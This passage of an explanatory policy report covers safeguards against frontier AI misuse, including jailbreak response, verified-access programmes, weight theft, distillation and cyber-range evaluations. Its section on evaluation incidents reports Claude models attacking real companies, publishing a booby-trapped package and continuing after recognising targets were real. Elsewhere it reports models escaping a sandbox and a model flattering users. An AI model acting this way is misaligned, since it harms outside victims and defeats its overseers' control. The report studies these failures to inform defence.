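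The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack or when they start. A widely publicised jailbreak might attract new attackers or prompt existing ones to start sooner, and risk would then cross the threshold earlier. Attackers can also keep using answers they saved before the model was withdrawn. Someone who knew which questions to ask could collect months' worth of advice in an afternoon and continue working after the model was gone.

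The researchers chose one month only as an example, and accept that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. Like the uplift model, the argument applies better to slow laboratory work than to hacking.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and had to withdraw both within days. After the US government learned of the Amazon researchers' report on getting past Fable 5's safeguards, it ordered Anthropic on June 12 to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models.

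The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

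Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained the classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers from CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model returned worldwide on July 1.

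The episode shows that a company can switch off a hosted model for all its users on the day it decides to. It is much weaker evidence that doing so prevented harm, because less capable models could produce the same results, so attackers probably lost little. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software lost a service without warning, and the cyberdefenders using Mythos 5 lost a tool Anthropic had given them to protect important systems. Better information about users would have allowed a narrower suspension.

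The episode also didn't test the grace-period argument, because the reported bypass wasn't a universal jailbreak. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, less than the month that Clymer and colleagues allow, but the repair addressed only one known technique. A developer facing a jailbreak that worked on every kind of request might need much longer to fix the safeguards, and would have to keep the model offline or accept the risk in the meantime.

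### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic argued afterwards that developers and governments had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks justify such a drastic response. The severity scale that it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low rating | High rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
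| Breadth | It works only for a narrow target | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and available online |

The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Anthropic says the technique in Amazon's report would rate very low for capability gain. At the other extreme, if attackers were using a jailbreak to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic says it would start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also promised that a team would monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

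A shared scale could shorten an argument like the one in June, but people would still have to agree on the ratings. A developer has a commercial reason to rate flaws in its own product as minor, so outside testers need enough access to check. Ratings can also go out of date quickly, because a jailbreak that only a few specialists could find becomes easy to obtain once someone posts it online.

The scale is useful only for jailbreaks that somebody reports. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, and lets researchers publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises this openness but criticises the programme's narrow scope. The programme doesn't pay for reports or cover jailbreaks related to biological or chemical weapons. Most other laboratories exclude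 jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes altogether.

### When a model can't be recalled

A provider can correct a model after release only while it controls the copies in use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, a hosted model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI replaced it with the previous version for its users.

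OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If someone had found a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked hosting sites to remove the old one. This would have helped users who wanted the correction and made the faulty version harder to find. But anyone who already had a copy could have kept using and sharing it, including people who preferred the faulty version.

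Even with a hosted model, banning accounts or withdrawing the model does not remove what other models have already learned from its answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba used answers it collected from Claude to help train its Qwen models.

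## API-only access, identity checks and trusted users

A provider can screen requests, ban accounts and withdraw a model only while the model runs on servers the provider controls. Keeping the weights on those servers, known as API-only access, prevents users from removing the other safeguards. It does little by itself, since an API with no other safeguards would answer anyone who paid.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this approach its name and much of its theory. Publishing a model's weights gives people a file they can copy as well as a tool they can use, whereas a hosted service lets them use the tool without getting the file. Shevlane argues that developers can't achieve the same thing by publishing a model with parts missing. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive answers. They left out the code that produced the text, so people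 either couldn't use the chatbot at all or found replacement code online and could use all of it.

Structured access combines rules about who may use a model, and for what, with measures that stop people from altering or rebuilding it. The rules do little if a rejected applicant can get the weights from an approved user. With GPT-3, an early example, OpenAI generally allowed some uses, forbade others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. It could change these rules at any time because every request passed through its servers.

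*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, a hosted app, an API, downloadable weights, and fully open. Each step towards openness makes outside research easier and control harder. Solaiman treats the choice between approved users and the general public as a separate decision. A developer can restrict a download to approved researchers but can't see whether they share the file. Approved API users can share only their login, which the provider can cancel.

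### Checking who is asking

Verified identity gives a provider information that the text of a request can't. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a system that uses this information. The provider defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each one requires. A classifier then decides whether the model's answer falls into one of these categories. If it does, the system checks the user's credentials and either delivers the answer or withholds it and explains which verification the user would need. Everyday answers need no credential check, and the system refuses clearly harmful requests from any user.

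A question about how human antibodies recognise a virus could come from a vaccine researcher or be one piece of a dangerous project. An ordinary classifier has to estimate which is more likely from the wording. The classifier in Wybitul's system only has to identify the subject as virology, which is easier. Inventing an excuse doesn't help a malicious user because the system ignores excuses. Splitting a project into small questions also helps less than it would with an ordinary classifier, since each question is still about virology.

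In the earlier example, 1,000 people a month ask for help turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and ten of them are criminals. Suppose 900 of the 990 legitimate testers pass an identity check, and one criminal passes with false documents. The provider can then help 900 testers and one criminal. Without the check, it had to either help everyone, including all ten criminals, or refuse everyone. The other 90 testers get no help because they fail the check, perhaps because they work for themselves or won't hand over their documents.

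Wybitul suggests starting with just two levels. Most content would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an organisation's email address and confirmation from its authorised representative. When the classifier is unsure, the model would still answer, and the system would keep extra records for review.

The proposal also includes a new kind of classifier, built into the model. During training, a small module would learn only from examples in one risk category, and a gate would learn to switch the module on when the model needed that knowledge. The provider could then monitor when the gate switched the module on. Wybitul hasn't tested this design, and it may not work in large models. The rest of the proposal doesn't depend on it, because separate classifiers can already sort answers by subject.

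The title is an overstatement, however. Some harmful projects can be split into tasks that fall outside every restricted category, like the ordinary web-development tasks that the Iranian spyware operator gave Claude. Credentials are also weak evidence of intent. One of the virology projects that worried Anthropic was planned for a military research institute, which could easily supply an official email address and someone to vouch for its staff. A provider therefore has to decide which institutions to trust, as well as whether applicants work for them.

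### Access for cyber defenders

Anthropic began with a short list of partners. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for wide release, to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It called the scheme Project Glasswing, and later extended it to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The partners moved to Mythos 5 in June. By October, other security teams could apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers:

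| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

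Defense Access covers the work that the guardrails blocked during the Hugging Face break-in. A two-day wait would still be too long for a company with an intruder in its network, so the programme mainly helps those who apply before they need it. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have some requests blocked by mistake. In every tier, it forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

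OpenAI opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, and added higher tiers in April. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares replies to the same requests across tiers. When a user asked for a working demonstration of an attack on a published software flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 flagged the chat or offered defensive help. With trusted access, the same model built the demonstration but declined to try the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, wrote an attack tool and used it to break into a test server.

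OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The two models would therefore score similarly on capability tests, but releasing GPT-5.5-Cyber to the public would be much riskier.

Restricted models have since become far stronger. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated as high severity. The model also helped them develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised offensive work, and said the tier's other approved customers would get access within weeks. On the same day it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber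 to the whole tier. Releasing models in this order gives a small group time to find and repair flaws before more people can use the same model to look for them.

### Separate permissions for biology

Clearance for cybersecurity doesn't bring clearance for biology. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it planned to give selected biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards still in place. The Cyber Verification Program has three tiers of increasing access, all of which adjust only the cyber safeguards. A team with permission to attack a power grid's computers therefore gets no extra help with virology, and even the highest tier doesn't bring anyone closer to joining the biology programme.

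The biology programme took longer to open. In August 2026 Anthropic had enrolled only its first participants, and most professional biologists still had to use weaker models. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed separate application routes for security teams and life scientists. Both groups use the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, and they get almost the same performance on work that the safeguards rarely interrupt. In a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%.

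OpenAI also runs a separate access programme for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to verify their identity, organisation and authority to apply on its behalf, and to describe a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Laboratories that want the company's most capable biology models have to apply separately for another product, GPT-Rosalind.

Keeping permissions separate limits the damage when an account is stolen. Suppose 500 people have clearance for cybersecurity and 300 others for biology. If either clearance lifted every safeguard, a thief who wanted help with biology could steal any of the 800 accounts. With separate clearances, only the 300 biology accounts would provide that help. This is an example of the principle of least privilege in computer security, under which each user gets only the access their work requires.

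Anthropic applies the same principle to how customers use the model. A security firm cleared to test its own systems with Claude needs further approval to use it on clients' behalf. In an approved managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and review the results, and the client never sends requests to the model.

### Borrowed logins and insiders

The person using an account may not be its verified owner. Solaiman notes that a provider can't fully monitor whether approved users share their logins or screens, and the poxvirus grant application came through a resold account. Accounts with enhanced access are more attractive to thieves than ordinary ones because the provider has lifted some safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that developers require better security from users who have them. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group reportedly got into a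 restricted Anthropic model within days of its launch.

Anthropic's programme makes stolen logins harder to use. Organisations with Defense Access must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, they can no longer use long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. The ban on long-lived keys is sensible because an attacker like the ShinyHunters affiliate needs only hours, so replacing keys weekly may be too slow.

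Better login security doesn't stop an approved employee who means harm. Anthropic requires background checks for the two higher tiers, and the caps on users keep the groups small. OpenAI requires biology customers to review access periodically, name someone to watch for insider threats, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These measures rely heavily on the customer. In Anthropic's programme, organisations attest that the required controls are in place, and OpenAI's 24-hour deadline helps only if someone notices the misuse.

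The provider can also monitor cleared users, and Anthropic normally requires them to accept data retention for this purpose. But organisations already exempt from retention on its Fable or Mythos models can keep the exemption for internal work. This protects confidential material but makes it harder for Anthropic to catch a rogue employee. The Frontier Model Forum accepts a similar compromise for users who handle classified information.

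A larger programme will admit more people who might abuse it, however good the checks are. If one cleared person in 10,000 misused the access each year, a programme with 400 people would have one case every 25 years on average, and a programme with 40,000 would have four a year. The larger programme might still reduce risk overall if its members repaired enough flaws, but its designers can't assume that vetting has removed the danger.

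### Smaller defenders and foreign users

A small programme leaves out most of the organisations that attackers might target. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, described Project Glasswing at its launch as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies. A regional hospital runs much of the same software as these companies but has fewer people to protect it. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across leading models.

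Anthropic's later access tiers partly address this objection. An independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains open-source software can now apply for Defense Access with a government identity document and a paid subscription. Approval for offensive work is harder to get. Individuals can't apply for it, and a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work.

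Another answer is to give defenders a model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic is also building the model into other companies' security products in this way, and has set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. This should help organisations with no security specialists more than clearance to use the model directly, since they wouldn't know what to ask it. Some risk remains because a list of unrepaired flaws is also useful to attackers, so the service is safe only if customers scan code they are responsible for.

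Foreign defenders face a further obstacle, because the US government now influences who gets access. Anthropic works with the government to review every application for Specialized Access. In June 2026, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners approved by the Trump administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). Identity checks might have let American users keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when both were suspended earlier that month. But they would also have made it easier to exclude everyone else for much longer, since Anthropic would have lost fewer customers by complying.

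Identity checks also reduce users' privacy to some extent. Techzine reports that Anthropic's verification of consumers can involve storing a scan of an identity document, a photo or video, and measurements of the user's face. A thief who copied these records could use them to impersonate people elsewhere. Wybitul proposes that outside companies with existing identity-checking systems do the verification. This would keep the documents away from the AI developer, but another company would still hold them.

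### Who decides whom to trust

Private companies make most decisions about access, and they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI reserves similar powers over its biology customers. An applicant rejected from Anthropic's cyber programme can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the new application.

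Shevlane anticipates the objection that structured access concentrates power, and replies that governments can set the rules companies apply, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. Shevlane also doubts that publishing a model spreads power evenly, because people who download it can use it but have no say over how others use it, and organisations that are already powerful may benefit most. For example, an employer can use AI to monitor its workers, who can't use the same system to monitor their employer.

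This is a good reply to the claim that open release is automatically more democratic, but it doesn't show that the present arrangement is fair. When the US government stepped in, it approved particular customers, and OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default. Officials who choose customers one by one are no easier to hold to account than a company that does the same.

Toh and Jain compare three ways of setting the rules. Developers can act quickly, but nobody independent checks their decisions. Regulators have legal authority but move slowly and write coarse rules. They prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that would publish the criteria for each level of access and the evidence applicants need. Public criteria would let a rejected applicant show that a company had broken its own rules. Someone would still have to judge particular laboratories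 and governments, as most of the hard cases require.

### Stolen weights

All of these controls fail if someone steals a copy of the weights. Solaiman records that the weights of Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, first offered the model as a hosted service. The company had planned to publish them anyway, so the leak mainly reduced its time to prepare. A leak would be much more serious for a model that the developer never meant to publish.

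Running a large model takes expensive computers, so the most worrying thieves of model weights are well-funded groups and state actors of the kind Anthropic considered in its assessment of Mythos 5. OpenAI tightened its security after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. It later added stronger protection for the weights, isolated testing environments and tighter limits on network access. Outsiders can't easily judge how well such measures work, because describing them in detail would help thieves.

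### Distillation

Someone with only API access can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation), and can then publish the new model's weights. Blocking dangerous subjects limits what the answers contain, but a model that learns programming from those answers may also get better at cyberattacks, because the skills overlap.

Shevlane suggested in 2022 that providers limit the number of requests each user can make. The Alibaba campaign would have been hard to stop this way. If its nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts carried all 151 million exchanges over three months, each averaged about 330 a day, which a legitimate company's automated coding tools could also reach. A limit low enough to stop the campaign would have blocked many ordinary businesses, and the operators could have opened more accounts. Identity checks on every account would make that harder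 but would also burden every customer.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and isn't in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials, in July talks with the United States, defended it as standard practice.

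People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. The number of exchanges measures only how much a company collected, so it can't show how much its models improved. A good test would be to train the same model with and without the collected answers, but only the developers can do that.

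How much protection API-only access can give depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. If they rely on it heavily, as the US government claims, stopping it would considerably delay the arrival of similar models without safeguards and give defenders longer to prepare. If most of their progress comes from their own research, they would catch up almost as quickly without distillation.

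## Users, tools and outside defences

A provider controls its own servers and, to some extent, who can use them. It has much less control over a user's skill, money and equipment, or over the defences of the people that user might attack. Two people with the same model and safeguards can therefore pose very different risks.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analyses each threat in three parts: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) added a fourth part, societal resilience, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.

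| Factor | What it covers | A change in this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | The rules, infrastructure, permissions and oversight around the model | Someone connects a test machine to the internet |
| Threat source | Whoever or whatever could set off the harm, including attackers, careless staff and a model that misbehaves | A criminal gang recruits an experienced hacker |
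| Enabling capability | What the model can do without added safeguards | A new model completes an attack that the old one couldn't |
| Societal resilience | How well a society withstands harm and recovers from it | Hospitals repair a software flaw before attackers use it |

Under this scheme, a release crosses the risk threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next. Tse and colleagues recommend one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. This makes sense because the factors interact, but it gives outsiders little to check. It is also unclear whose resilience should count, since a model released in one country is often available in others with weaker defences.

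Capability is the easiest factor to test. Shanghai AI Lab tested models on breaking into practice servers and finding errors in laboratory protocols. In July 2025 it concluded that none had crossed its early-warning line for cyberattacks. For biology and chemistry, it couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the line, and said a firmer answer would need detailed study of the threats themselves.

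### Simulated networks and real ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. AISI reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step range called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That network was small and weakly defended, and AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

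AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and software monitors each computer for malicious activity. AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and must take over the administrator's account in the research section.

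Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with $30,000, the largest budget Clymer and colleagues' safety case allows for, could pay for about 178 runs at the lower price. Cost would therefore do little to limit such an attacker if they could use the model without its safeguards.

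Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence (at the usual 95% level) that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network under these conditions. They are much weaker evidence about any other network, because all 12 runs attacked the same one.

The conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result describes what a thief with the weights or a user with special permission might achieve, rather than what an ordinary customer might. A fault in the range's router let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, and they reached protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.

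Above all, nobody was trying to stop the models. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of detecting and removing an intruder. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so an attack of that length would finish undetected about 45% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, and an attack that long would finish undetected about 11% of the time. If the team had a 20% chance each hour, even the faster attack would finish only about 3% of the time. Real detection isn't this regular, and an attacker who expects a security team may work more quietly. Still, two models that scored 100% on the range could pose almost the same risk to a company that doesn't watch its network, but quite different risks to one that does.

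Other conditions made the test harder than many real attacks. The simulated company had no staff to trick and no forgotten old machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the network may have been more secure than many real ones. AISI also thought better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

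The result justifies the claim that these models, without safeguards, can take over a fairly well-protected but unmonitored network unaided if they start inside it. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further, saying it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. This inference seems reasonable because it concerns the weaker networks. Haigh also warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

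How often a model finds flaws in a product depends heavily on the target. The security company Irregular asked GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy targets, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The model solved none of the challenges in the top category, "Elite". Since its capability was the same throughout, a defender who could move a product from the easy category to the top one would remove most of the danger from this model, though perhaps not from later models.

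### Novices in a laboratory

A hacker needs little more than a computer, but someone making a biological virus also needs living cells, chemicals, specialised equipment and hands-on laboratory skill, none of which a language model supplies.

The trial whose results forecasters overestimated is the largest public test of whether AI helps with this practical work. The research organisation Active Site ran it for eight weeks with 153 novices. Four-fifths were undergraduates, and most had very little experience of biology. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

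The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to practise with a pipette, then grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and trained them only in laboratory safety. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

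Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, no better than the internet group. But 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among all participants, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

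After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced participants' chances of success or more than doubled them. This is fairly strong evidence against a fivefold benefit from mid-2025 models.

The models helped most when participants could follow step-by-step instructions. Assembling DNA required exact sequences and the right reagents, which the models often got wrong. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was about equally likely to request the correct ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show how an experienced person moves their hands.

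The trial gave everyone the same laboratory, so access to materials did not vary, but a real attacker would have to find a laboratory. If only one in ten would-be attackers could do so, and they were no more skilled than the rest, the AI group's 5.2% success rate would fall to about 0.5% across all would-be attackers. The trial also used a gene-therapy virus and stopped before any of the work needed to turn a pathogen into a weapon. But real attackers could take longer than eight weeks, work as a team or recruit someone with training.

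A user's training may matter more than any of these. A biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and already has the practical skills that the novices lacked. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of AI help for trained biologists, and no trial as large as Active Site's that used 2026 models. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare, and either short or limited to ten or fewer participants. The best evidence on novices therefore concerns models more than a year old, and the evidence on people with training comes mostly from written plans.

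### When a test reached real companies

In 2026, several of Anthropic's simulated cyberattacks became real ones because of a misconfigured network. The company was running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, which Irregular had built, was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases in July, and the company reported a fourth in September.

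| Model | What it did | How it responded to its situation |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's system and read someone's personal information | Tried to quit before the attack, then continued until it reached its usage limit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
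| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped package in PyPI, the public library of Python software | Repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The first three cases Anthropic disclosed required only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In a sealed environment, the same actions would have produced a test score without harming anyone.

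The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, so the exercise was impossible to solve. According to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, the model tried to quit eight times, but a second configuration fault kept it from exiting. It then looked for another way to finish the task and found a real machine. A working exit might have prevented the break-in even with the internet connection open.

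Outside defences limited some of the damage. PyPI's automatic security removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malicious code, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, neither of the two it could reach had noticed the intrusion.

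Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had written in their reasoning that the real systems were part of the exercise. After a closer investigation, it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

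Anthropic then built a simulated version of the faulty exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Better training seems to reduce the danger of a badly configured environment, although 30% is still far too high to rely on training. The newer models also wrote before every harmful action that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so their rate on real systems may be different.

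Any one of several other changes to the context might have prevented the harm, and none would have made the models less capable. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. It had also switched off the usual cyber safeguards, as is normal when measuring capability. It found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three cases it studied closely. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

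Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, though an earlier, smaller search had missed the Opus 4.6 case.

A sealed environment also has to withstand the model inside it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face first escaped from an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. As models get better at finding such flaws, a test environment that safely held one model may not hold its successor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate AISI test in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it then took unauthorised actions. AISI ran its later Zero Energy tests without internet access.

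### Adapting to capabilities that already exist

Society can also reduce risk after a capability has spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. The paper compares this to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions.

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrate them with fraudulent emails aimed at a company's staff. The company can avoid some attacks by making employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend against the rest by warning staff about suspicious messages and limiting who can open sensitive files. If a thief still gets in, false documents planted among the real ones can make the stolen material less useful.

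They argue that adaptation will become more necessary as more organisations learn to build powerful models. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used for GPT-3, a leading model in 2020. Safeguards don't help when developers choose not to use them. Adaptation also eases the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, since repairing a software flaw prevents misuse without blocking anyone's research.

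Screening DNA orders works in a similar way. A company that makes synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. These checks can stop an attacker whichever AI model they used, and they were among the mitigations in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Tse and colleagues give mandatory checks as an example of societal resilience. Making the checks mandatory is important because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check.

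In cybersecurity, the NCSC advises organisations to remove unnecessary internet connections, watch continuously for intruders, keep tested backups and repair flaws within hours instead of days. AI can help with the repairs. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British pilot schemes have used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems.

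A reasonable objection to relying on adaptation is that the defences may arrive too late. Suppose attackers need ten days after a repair is published to work out how to exploit the flaw. A company that installs repairs within a week is safe, while a hospital that takes 90 days is exposed for 80. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital's exposure rises only to 89 days, but the company's rises from zero to as many as six. Faster attacks therefore remove much of the protection that organisations got from installing repairs quickly, which explains why the NCSC now talks about hours.

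The NCSC's assessment supports part of this objection. *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, a summary of the agency's 2026 review by the trade association techUK, reports that the threat has grown faster than Britain's defences and that people can't repair flaws by hand as fast as machines find them. But most of the successful attacks among the 337 incidents the NCSC reviewed exploited familiar weaknesses, and none of the AI use it observed had created a new class of attack. Many organisations could still reduce their risk considerably with measures that have existed for years.

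Some of those measures don't require defenders to find every flaw first. A hospital with tested backups can recover from an attack that used an unknown flaw, and one that disconnects an obsolete machine no longer has to repair it. But these steps take money and staff. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence, while those with old technology become more attractive targets. The British government has set aside £2.4 million to subsidise basic security certification for smaller firms. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, pointed out that the government's wider plans contain no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Haigh expects open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

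## Protections that can be built into downloadable weights

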